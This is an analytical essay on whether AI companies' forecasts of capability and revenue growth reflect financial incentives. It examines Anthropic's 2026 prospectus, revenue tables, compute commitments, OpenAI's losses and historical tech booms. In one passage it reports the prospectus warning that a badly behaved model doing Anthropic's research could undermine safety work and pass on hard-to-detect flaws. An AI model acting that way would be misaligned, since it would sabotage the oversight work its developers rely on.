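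Capability could also keep growing at its recent pace while investors did badly. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto point out that a company's success attracts competitors, who eventually force its earnings growth down towards that of the whole economy. If several AI companies sold equally good models, competition would push prices down and customers would get most of the benefit. Suppose Anthropic reached $460 billion in revenue but could pay shareholders only a tenth of that, instead of a quarter. If investors still valued the company at 40 times that payout, it would be worth about $1.8 trillion, and the May investors would have earned less than 10% a year.

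## What AI companies and investors say about growth

Investors who paid 20 times Anthropic's run rate need years of rapid growth, so anyone who wants their money has a reason to predict it. Critics make versions of this charge. RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (2026), an opinion piece from May, objects that Anthropic's best-known figures are run rates rather than sales booked over a year. The State of Brand, a website, responded to Anthropic's claim that Claude was speeding up its own development by complaining that people with billions of dollars at stake chose which numbers to publish and when. It doesn't accuse the company of inventing those numbers.

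A company can give a flattering picture without saying anything false by quoting its run rate instead of its annual revenue. At the end of 2025 Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), while its revenue for the whole year was about $4.6 billion. Both figures can be correct, because a company that grows ninefold within a year earns most of its revenue in the last few months.

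### Incentive, selection and self-fulfilment

The need to raise money could affect forecasts of AI progress in three ways, and one of them makes the forecasts more accurate.

The most familiar explanation for optimistic forecasts is that founders exaggerate to attract investors. *Biases in Multi-Year Management Financial Forecasts* (Christopher Armstrong, Antonio Davila, George Foster and John Hand, 2007), a study of private American companies with venture funding, found that managers' revenue forecasts were too high on average. Fundraising may not be the only cause, since founders are probably overconfident even without a financial incentive. The average also doesn't show whether a particular company's forecast is too high, and the study covered revenue, which can fall short even if the technology improves on schedule.

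A motive to exaggerate makes a forecast weaker evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that AI capability will keep its present doubling time for three more years. A chief executive who is raising money would predict this 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Hearing the prediction should raise the outsider's estimate only to 51%. Because the prediction still doesn't lower the estimate, critics are mistaken to treat the motive as a reason to expect a slowdown.

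Selection can bias the forecasts people hear even if everyone is honest. Suppose five founders forecast growth of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% a year in the same market, and actual growth turns out to be 50%. Their average forecast is exactly right. But if investors can fund only two companies and choose those with the highest forecasts, the public will mostly hear from the founders who expected 65% and 80%. The investors may not notice, since the experienced partners whom Kerr and colleagues studied could hardly tell future winners from failures. AI companies probably select their staff in a similar way, because people who expect rapid progress have more reason to join and to accept shares as part of their pay. Nobody seems to have measured how much either kind of selection affects AI forecasts.

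The remaining mechanism is self-fulfilment. The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, with the example of a sound bank that fails because a rumour of insolvency makes its customers withdraw their money. Since the 1990s, the sociology of expectations has studied how forecasts change the technologies they describe. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a promise about a technology can become a requirement for engineers once funders and other firms plan around it. In a 2006 review of the field, Mads Borup and colleagues stressed that shared expectations attract money and coordinate people who have no contract with one another.

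Moore's law is a standard example. In the early 1990s, American chipmakers began publishing a shared roadmap of what each future generation of chips would need, and it became international later that decade. With the roadmap, a maker of chip-printing equipment could spend years on a machine that would be useful only if other suppliers' parts were ready at the same time. Each chipmaker also had to assume its rivals would keep to the schedule, so falling behind was dangerous. The last edition appeared in 2016, after the doublings had slowed.

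A widely shared forecast can still fail because of physical limits. In the early 2000s Intel expected to build 10-gigahertz processors, but clock speeds stalled at little more than a third of that.

AI companies have no shared roadmap, but raising enough money can help make their forecasts come true more directly. They attract investment by predicting better models, spend much of it on compute, and use the compute to train better models. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute would make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, even with no new methods. But each further step costs more, and investors who lose confidence can make a pessimistic forecast come true by withholding money.

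### Statements made while raising private money

In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published an essay called "Three Observations". He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that linear gains in intelligence have "super-exponential" value to society. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

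Altman's first observation implies that intelligence, on his scale, does not grow exponentially. Each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so resources have to grow exponentially for intelligence to grow linearly. The case for spending the money therefore rests on his third observation. If each unit of intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, it also has to be worth about ten times as much, and Altman offered no measurement to show that it is.

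The next month, OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $300 billion (Weber and Renbarger, 2025, *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*). The timing fits the charge that AI companies have a financial incentive to predict growth. But the claim was modest, since it covered only "the near future", and it was correct about investment, which the largest technology companies increased by more than three-quarters in 2026. OpenAI's own orders for data centres helped make the prediction come true.

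Weber and Renbarger also reported that in September 2025 Anthropic expected its run rate to rise from about $1 billion at the start of the year to $9 billion by the end, which it did. With only four months to go, this was much easier than predicting several years ahead. Still, the forecast was accurate even though Anthropic had just raised $13 billion and had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

Some investors were frank about how much the spending assumed. David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, had spent two years asking where the revenue to pay for all the AI chips would come from. He argued that only artificial general intelligence (AGI) could justify the investments that companies were planning for the coming decade. His claim is conditional, though it is sometimes taken as a prediction that AGI will arrive. Someone who accepts it but doubts that AGI will arrive in time should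 expect investors to lose a lot of money.

Early in 2026, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that exponential growth continues "until it doesn't". She added that each year people at the company had expected the trend to break, and each year they had been wrong. This is a useful description of Anthropic's experience, but it doesn't help forecast how long the trend will last, because it is consistent with the trend ending next month or continuing for twenty years.

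In an interview that February with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, her brother Dario, the chief executive, said he expected extremely capable systems within a few years. But he said Anthropic could not buy compute as if revenue were certain to follow on time, because growth that came a year late could bankrupt the company.

Suppose a company has $10 billion in revenue, expects $100 billion next year, and orders $60 billion of compute to serve the new customers. If revenue only triples, which would be very fast growth by almost any other standard, the company earns $30 billion and owes $60 billion. Amodei made a strong claim about capability and a much weaker one about revenue, and he based his purchases on the weaker one. This is some evidence that he meant both claims, since a company that believed its most optimistic forecast would have ordered more.

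The language grew bolder as Anthropic approached a stock-market listing. "If anything, the speed will accelerate further," its co-founder Jack Clark told reporters in May, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 1 June Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In a public notice of a few sentences, Anthropic said it was neither offering to sell securities nor asking anyone to buy them. Rule 135 of the Securities Act limits such notices to basic facts about the offering.

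Three days later Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a long account of how much of the company's research Claude was doing. Its timeline gives "20XX?" as the date for the stage at which AI agents build and train new models by themselves. The essay was good publicity for a company about to sell shares, as The State of Brand's argument implies, but a company that only wanted to promise investors an early date would not have left the date uncertain.

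### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

Anthropic made its prospectus, or S-1, public on 26 October 2026. Companies file an S-1 before their initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of their shares to the public. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* describes an ordinary S-1 as a mixture of due diligence and sales pitch, and Anthropic's contains a great deal of both.

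In a draft of its IPO pitch that Reuters reviewed, Anthropic argued that AI would transform the economy far more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet had, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that the company described a future "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". Anthropic also cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative economic impact would reach $22.5 trillion by 2031, and said this was probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

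Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives the largest number, an estimate that the world's knowledge workers produced $40 trillion of output in 2025. That is about a third of world output. The article treats the figure as Anthropic's implied market, though the company did not call it that. Because the estimate covers a past year, slow growth later can't prove it wrong. It also doesn't show how much of that work AI will do, or how much customers will pay for it when competing companies offer to do it too.

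Anthropic was much more guarded about its own growth, warning that it could slow "more rapidly than we anticipate" as the market matures, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Its revenue growth had already slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, less than a third of the previous quarter's rate. Revenue growing at 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple in a year, so the slowdown is not a sign that growth has hit a ceiling, but a forecast based on the spring's rate would have been far too high by the autumn.

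The warnings matter more because Anthropic has committed to so much spending. Its purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing power and chips, reached nearly $901 billion in its latest filing before the listing, according to Ghaffary and Forgash's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company must pay at least $417 billion of that however its business performs.

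Customers mostly pay Anthropic according to how much they use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Anthropic therefore warned that slower growth than expected could strain its cash supply and make it more likely to default on its financing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Amodei had described the same danger to Patel eight months earlier, but the S-1 attaches a sum to it.

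The commitments make it possible to estimate roughly how much growth Anthropic is counting on:

- About half of the $901 billion is due by the end of 2030, and about $71 billion of that in the year to September 2027. This leaves some $380 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year.
- Compute cost Anthropic 48% of its sales in the second quarter of 2026. To keep it at that share, average revenue over those years would have to be about $240 billion.
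- That is three times the run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Reaching it by the middle of the period, in spring 2029, takes growth of a little over 50% a year.

That is faster than the 39% a year that the investors of May 2026 might need, but far slower than Anthropic's recent growth. The company is thus betting that its revenue growth will slow a lot, and it would be in difficulty only if growth slowed even more. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic will sign further contracts and can leave some of its current ones. For example, it pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use Nvidia chips under a deal that runs into 2029, but from early 2027 it can cancel with 90 days' notice. This right to cancel suggests that Anthropic is not sure growth will stay exponential.

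Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed Anthropic's S-1 at length, concludes that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement through AI-led research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal business.

Most of what Anthropic wrote about the risks of this research concerns safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a badly behaved model could undermine that work. CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that models could also pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to test them properly.

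These warnings made headlines. A model can be dangerous in these ways only if it is very capable, so the warnings are not a sign of modesty about the technology, though some readers may have taken them that way. The passages about a maturing market and fixed costs are far more relevant to whether exponential growth will continue than those about human extinction.

### How legal liability changes the wording

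Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstates an important fact or is misleading because it leaves one out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A 1995 law shields many predictions by companies already on the stock market, but it excludes IPOs. Courts may still reject a claim about a failed prediction if the company gave specific warnings alongside the prediction.

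A company preparing to go public has a motive to sound cautious as well as optimistic. Mint counted 88 risk factors over 93 pages in Anthropic's S-1, and Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that even the company's stated purpose, to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, comes with the words "We cannot assure you". These passages are poor evidence that Anthropic privately expects to fail, since its lawyers would have wanted most of them anyway.

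The effect of the legal setting is clearest where Anthropic discussed competition both in investor meetings and in its S-1. Potential investors asked about cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. In meetings that autumn, the company played down this competition and said that few businesses relied on such models, according to Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues in *Growth-slowdown dynamics*. In the S-1, it warned that the differences between advanced models might narrow. Both statements are defensible. On the developer platform Vercel, downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, while Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to figures cited by Yeni Şafak. But an investor who heard only the first statement would have had a very different idea of how secure the company's growth was from one who read only the second.

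Anthropic began presenting its shares to investors on 10 November, and the video it made for them includes a forecast about AI-led research. In the part Willison transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown explains "compute multipliers", the company's name for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of compute can train a model that used to need 100. Multipliers stack, so a second fourfold one would cut the need to about six. Brown says that as Anthropic approaches recursive self-improvement, Claude will discover multipliers by itself, and their number will "grow faster and faster".

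This is a claim of superexponential growth, made to people deciding whether to buy shares. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the research loop may still be too weak to sustain itself, but Brown doesn't mention this in the passage that Willison transcribed.

Brown introduces the prediction with "we believe", a phrase that matters in American securities law. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if leaving out facts makes the opinion misleading. The rules for recorded presentations are somewhat different, but companies commonly phrase predictions as beliefs there too. Investors can tell fairly well from this kind of statement what the company wants them to expect, though they learn very little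 about how confident it is.

Three days later Amodei spoke to investors at JPMorgan's headquarters and sounded much as he had in February. Ghaffary and Forgash report that he called compute "the deepest business dilemma that the company faces". Anthropic needs enough of it to serve its customers and develop new technology, he said, but with too much "you can financially overextend yourself". He said that he wanted to "underpromise and overdeliver".

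The IPO price gives his last remark some support. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83, and the first trade on 19 November was at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At the opening price, those shares would have raised about $28 billion more. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reports that in the S-1 the founders quoted advice never to let the company be worth more than its true value. But the low price is weak evidence of restraint, because companies usually sell IPO shares for less than the market will pay, and existing shareholders kept most of their stock and gained from the rise.

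### Pessimists with money in AI

A financial interest in AI does not always make investors optimistic about its progress. In November 2024 Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested heavily in AI, said on a podcast that the leading models all seemed to be hitting the same ceiling. He was wrong. OpenAI had released the first reasoning model two months earlier, so he may have seen one wave of progress levelling off and missed the start of the next.

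Bill Gurley, a longtime partner at the venture firm Benchmark, predicted in 2026 that AI was heading for a reset. His forecast was about funding and prices, so the steady rise in capability doesn't count against it. Anthropic still completed a record IPO in November, though the Nasdaq 100 was 7% below its peak when the company published its prospectus.

Venture investors don't always gain from optimism, however. High valuations make their existing shares worth more, but new ones more expensive. A ceiling on the big models would also help smaller companies that build products on top of them, and venture firms own many of those. Sceptics can have a financial motive too. The research firm New Constructs, which called Anthropic's listing "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility", sells ratings of shares. Nearly all forecasters have some motive, so a motive alone isn't enough reason to dismiss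 a forecast.

### Executives who asked for a slowdown

Anthropic's requests to slow AI development fit less well with the charge that AI companies' claims about growth serve their financial interests. In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause while it was preparing to go public, as Fortune (2026) reported, and in September Amodei called for the whole industry to pace itself. On the day of the listing, he compared AI's help with research to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), he said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and use the rest of the speed to build its models properly.

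The historian Margaret O'Mara told Reuters that companies that went public during the dotcom boom could promise "big, safe growth", while AI companies call their own product dangerous. That is unusual, but warning that a technology is too powerful also advertises it. Amodei's 90 miles an hour is still 50% faster than 60.

On Mowshowitz's reading of the draft S-1, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever other companies do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic told investors in the same draft that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. According to Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter.

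Several investors nevertheless told Hirsch and colleagues that Anthropic could keep growing if it slowed some of its development, because most of its revenue comes from businesses that have only begun to use AI. The 80% figure is compatible with their view, because customers who tend to switch to the newest model when it appears wouldn't necessarily stop paying if the next one came late. But they might well leave if a rival's model arrived on time, so the company's offer depends on its rivals.

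OpenAI and Anthropic ordered pauses in training in 2026. The pauses were short, but they are better evidence of sincerity than the speeches because they delayed products.

### Numbers that outsiders can check

The best answer to the charge comes from METR and Epoch AI, which don't sell AI and both found that capability grew rapidly up to 2026. Companies had an interest in claiming such growth, but the claim was true for tasks that a computer can check. Even if investors' expectations helped cause the growth by funding it, the capability is still real.

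The charge is much stronger where companies choose their own measures. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic told investors that its engineers were adding 45 times as much code as in 2024, up from the eight times it reported in June. If the amount of code were a good measure of progress, the company's research would have sped up more than fivefold in a few months. METR estimated that the speedup since October 2025 was less than twofold, so an investor who extrapolated from the code figures would expect far too much.

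## Whether revenue and returns have followed capability

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than counts of code, especially once a company has to report it to a regulator. But it measures capability only indirectly, because it depends on what people will pay for one company's models when they could use another's.

### Revenue up to December 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to IPO filings reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to documents it gave to investors, which Jin reported on in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

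The table gives quarterly revenue in billions of dollars. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports Anthropic's last two figures, and the earlier ones come from subtracting the company's filed totals. OpenAI's second-quarter loss of $10.1 billion was 150% of its revenue, which puts revenue at $6.7 billion. Its first-quarter revenue is calculated from the 18% growth reported in ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*.

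| Quarter | Anthropic | Growth in the quarter | OpenAI | Growth in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 48% | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 131% | 5.7 | – |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 144% | 6.7 | 18% |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 47% | 10.0 | about 50% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, slightly above the 45% it had first estimated but far below the second quarter's 144%. The slowdown lengthened the revenue doubling time implied by those rates from 2.3 months to 5.4. Anthropic also added fewer dollars in the third quarter ($5.4 billion) than in the second ($6.8 billion), as a logistic curve does after its inflection point.

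One quarter of slower growth is weak evidence of a ceiling. Anthropic had grown by almost the same percentage in the last quarter of 2025, before two exceptional quarters in which coding agents caught on with businesses. OpenAI sped up as Anthropic slowed. Together the two companies added $7.9 billion in the second quarter and $8.7 billion in the third, so Anthropic probably lost some of its growth to OpenAI. Mowshowitz blamed the slowdown on a run of Claude models that users disliked, and expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter because of Claude Opus 5.5.

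The first figure since the quarter ended doesn't support him yet. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. If that is October's revenue times twelve, revenue grew about 19% in the two months after the middle of the third quarter, a rate of only 30% a quarter.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in a November interview that it had ended September with close to $50 billion in annualised revenue. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) cites unnamed people who said the figure was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's own outlook. They mostly blamed the weak debut of its new model, GPT-6.2.

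These run rates call for some caution. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its own. Leaked figures can also be far off. In late September Axios had put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion, also from unnamed sources. Quarterly totals can mislead too. Even if OpenAI's revenue stayed flat at a $50 billion run rate from September to the end of the year, the company would bring in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third.

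Over a full year, revenue has kept up with capability. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, while a time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold in a year. The two multiples aren't directly comparable, since an hour on METR's scale has no fixed price, but customers clearly paid for the improvement.

### Losses and the price of the shares

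Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that investors can exchange for shares. When its shares became more valuable, it had to record the notes' higher value as a loss, although it paid out no cash. On 30 June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, compared with the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding.

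The operating result, which leaves out such charges, is more informative. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The third quarter included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

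OpenAI's finances are much weaker. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Forlini cites a forecast that it would burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate.

Shareholders' returns also depend on what they paid. Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share was above its target range of $70 to $78. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total raised at more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google and Nvidia, and the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. That valuation was between 18 and 19 times its run rate, a slightly lower multiple than investors had paid in May.

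Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day on the Nasdaq. By 24 November they had fallen to $81.91, below the IPO price of $83, as Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. They touched $73.85 the next day, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026), but by 4 December they were 45% above the IPO price, at about $120.

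The price had risen by more than 60% in nine days, while Anthropic's latest quarterly results stayed the same. Small changes in the profits investors expect many years from now can move the price that much. Those who invested in May 2026 have done well so far, but their gains are unrealized.

### How better models can earn less

AI companies charge business customers mostly by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. According to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak, the price of AI text processing fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, halving roughly every four months. For total spending to stay level, customers had to use 34 times as many tokens.

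OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Anthropic told investors that price reductions and discounts had lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. With the same usage at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Price cuts therefore caused only a small part of the drop in growth from 144%, though the September cut had little time to take effect.

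Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total AI spending as long as usage kept growing at its current pace. Even if he is right, profit also depends on what each token costs to produce. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. It had bought extra capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones.

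Rivals limit how long a developer can charge a high price. Epoch AI estimates that the best freely downloadable models are about four months behind the leading closed ones, and the Chinese company Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so it has to keep releasing new ones to retain its customers.

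A developer's revenue therefore depends partly on its lead over its competitors, which a graph of the best models doesn't show. It also depends on qualities that tests may miss. OpenAI had the best public score on Epoch's index in September 2026, yet Anthropic's revenue that quarter was 70% higher. One early tester of GPT-6.2, quoted by Forlini, praised its ability to operate a computer as "nuts" but hated other things about it and still preferred Opus 5.5 for coding.

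Falling prices are more dangerous for a company with fixed costs. Mowshowitz lists contracts under which Anthropic will pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". Yeni Şafak calculates that the company's $417 billion of firm commitments equal nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of the first half of 2026. At the third quarter's pace, they equal just over six years of sales. Rapid revenue growth produced that drop within months, and a price war could reverse it just as fast.

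OpenAI has less margin for a revenue shortfall. It has committed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of 2030. Spread evenly over four years, that would be $188 billion a year, almost four times its annualised revenue in November.

### If the money runs out first

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has warned that AI progress could hit an unexpected technical wall. Investors who had counted on steady progress would then pull out, which could cause a financial crash. Revenue could also disappoint first, while models were still improving. Investors could then stop paying for data centres, and capability growth could slow because developers had too little compute.

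About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as partners finding finance, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). Anthropic warned investors that if lenders become more cautious, the promised computing capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more.

CoreWeave, which builds data centres and rents them to AI companies, already faces this problem. It once borrowed at 9.75% a year, but by October 2026 bond investors wanted almost 15%, according to Truthout's *As the AI Bubble Threatens to Burst, We Must Prepare to Fight*, an article that campaigns against government rescues. On a $10 billion loan, the increase would add about $500 million a year in interest. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on the day news of OpenAI's flat revenue came out. OpenAI had cut its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and still had trouble filling it.

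The largest technology companies now also depend on lenders, since most of them spend more on data centres and chips than their operations bring in. Much of the newer debt is in bank loans and private credit, which outsiders know little about, according to a paper by Stijn van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, described in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026).

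*AI vs. the railroads* (Noahpinion, 2026) argues that rising debt makes a bust more damaging without making it obviously more likely. In summer 2025, AI revenue was growing more slowly than spending, but the companies mostly paid in cash. A year later, revenue had grown faster than spending, but debt had grown too, so a revenue slowdown could now leave borrowers unable to pay. The International Monetary Fund worries about a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives. Google and Amazon could suffer from several of these at once because they are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers.

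A funding crisis would take a while to affect capability. Existing data centres would keep running, and builders would probably finish those nearly complete. If spending on compute merely stopped growing, the estimates in the section on inputs imply that the time horizon would double every seven to 16 months instead of every four. A crash that cut spending would slow progress further, although surviving companies could buy chips and buildings cheaply from failed ones.

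If developers ran out of money, someone who looked only at METR's graph might conclude that AI methods had reached their limit. To tell the two apart, they would have to check whether growth in compute slowed before growth in capability did.

### Two hundred earlier building booms

William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies from the past three centuries and found about 200 booms that required a physical buildout, as railways and data centres do. Three in four ended in a bust, including British bicycle-making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak, as Warren and Gildea (2026) report in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*.

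With about 200 cases, the high failure rate is unlikely to be a fluke. But the rate depends on what counts as a boom and a bust, and historical records may preserve spectacular failures better than booms that faded quietly. A technology can also stay useful after a bust, as bicycles did after the bicycle companies' shares collapsed.

Warren and Gildea think AI resembles the earlier busts in two ways. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outsiders provide much of the money for construction, often as loans. But earlier builders built more than customers were paying for, and AI companies so far have not. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service.

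That margin won't last without more growth. They calculate that revenue has to grow by 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years:

- Revenue is now 1.43 times the yearly cost.
- After two years of 64% growth, it would be 1.43 × 1.64² = 3.8 times today's cost.
- The yearly cost must therefore be on course to almost quadruple.
- If revenue grew by 40% a year instead, it would cover only about 73% of that cost.

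OpenAI and Anthropic together grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, so 64% a year is well below that pace, but it is far above OpenAI's pace in October and November. Companies can cancel some undelivered chip orders, which would lower the cost and the growth they need.

Ed Zitron, who runs a public-relations firm and writes a technology newsletter, thinks AI is a bubble and its revenue has never justified the spending. In *The Hater's Guide to the AI Bubble* (July 2025), he compared more than $560 billion of capital expenditure by five companies over two years with about $35 billion of AI revenue. The comparison overstates the gap because chips and buildings last for several years. If they last five, $560 billion comes to $112 billion a year before electricity and staff, but $35 billion would still have covered less than a third of that.

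Zitron's figures and Gildea's can both be roughly right. Zitron counted money spent on data centres that weren't yet open, while Gildea's 143% leaves those out. Revenue also rose sharply in the 16 months between the two sets of figures. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone had revenue equal to almost half of Zitron's $35 billion.

Another of Zitron's objections has held up better. Cloud companies earn much of their AI revenue from developers that lose money and pay their bills with investors' cash, some of which comes from the cloud companies themselves. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion and operating costs of about $38 billion, so customers' money covered roughly 70% of their costs. If all infrastructure revenue came from developers in that position, customers' money would cover about 100% of the yearly cost of today's data centres,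 not 143%, leaving no margin for new ones. This is a rough worst case, since many ordinary businesses also rent AI chips.

### What market prices imply about growth

Economists have also tried to work out from bond prices whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish start from a standard relation:

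real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. Long-term rates would therefore rise as soon as investors expected AI to cause explosive growth or kill everyone.

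Suppose impatience is 1% and γ is 1. With expected growth of 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If investors were certain that in 20 years growth would jump to 30% a year, a 30-year bond would have to pay an average of about 12%. In January 2023 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was under 2%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. They also found that countries with higher growth forecasts tended to have higher real rates, which gives the relation some empirical support.

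Low interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. Someone who expects explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds but might wait years to profit, and someone who correctly bets on extinction would not survive to spend the money. The link between expected growth and interest rates also assumes that most savers would share in the growth. If the gains went to a few people, the others would have no reason to save less. They might save more because they feared losing their jobs, which would lower rates.

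In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured changes in American bond yields, rather than their level, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on government, inflation-linked and corporate bonds fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Under the same kind of theory, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or vast abundance, were less likely.

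Their method compares each model with what investors had expected of it. If investors expected a large improvement and got a moderate one, yields could fall even though capability had risen. There were also few major releases in those two years, and many other things move bond prices over several weeks. More recently, CNA reported soaring bond yields in November 2026, but investors also expected central banks to raise interest rates, so the rise isn't a sign that they had started to expect explosive growth.

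In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. They use a model to estimate how large a productivity boom would justify the spending planned up to 2027. That estimate reflects what managers expect only if they invest sensibly. Managers who feared falling behind their rivals might spend just as much even if they expected a smaller boom.

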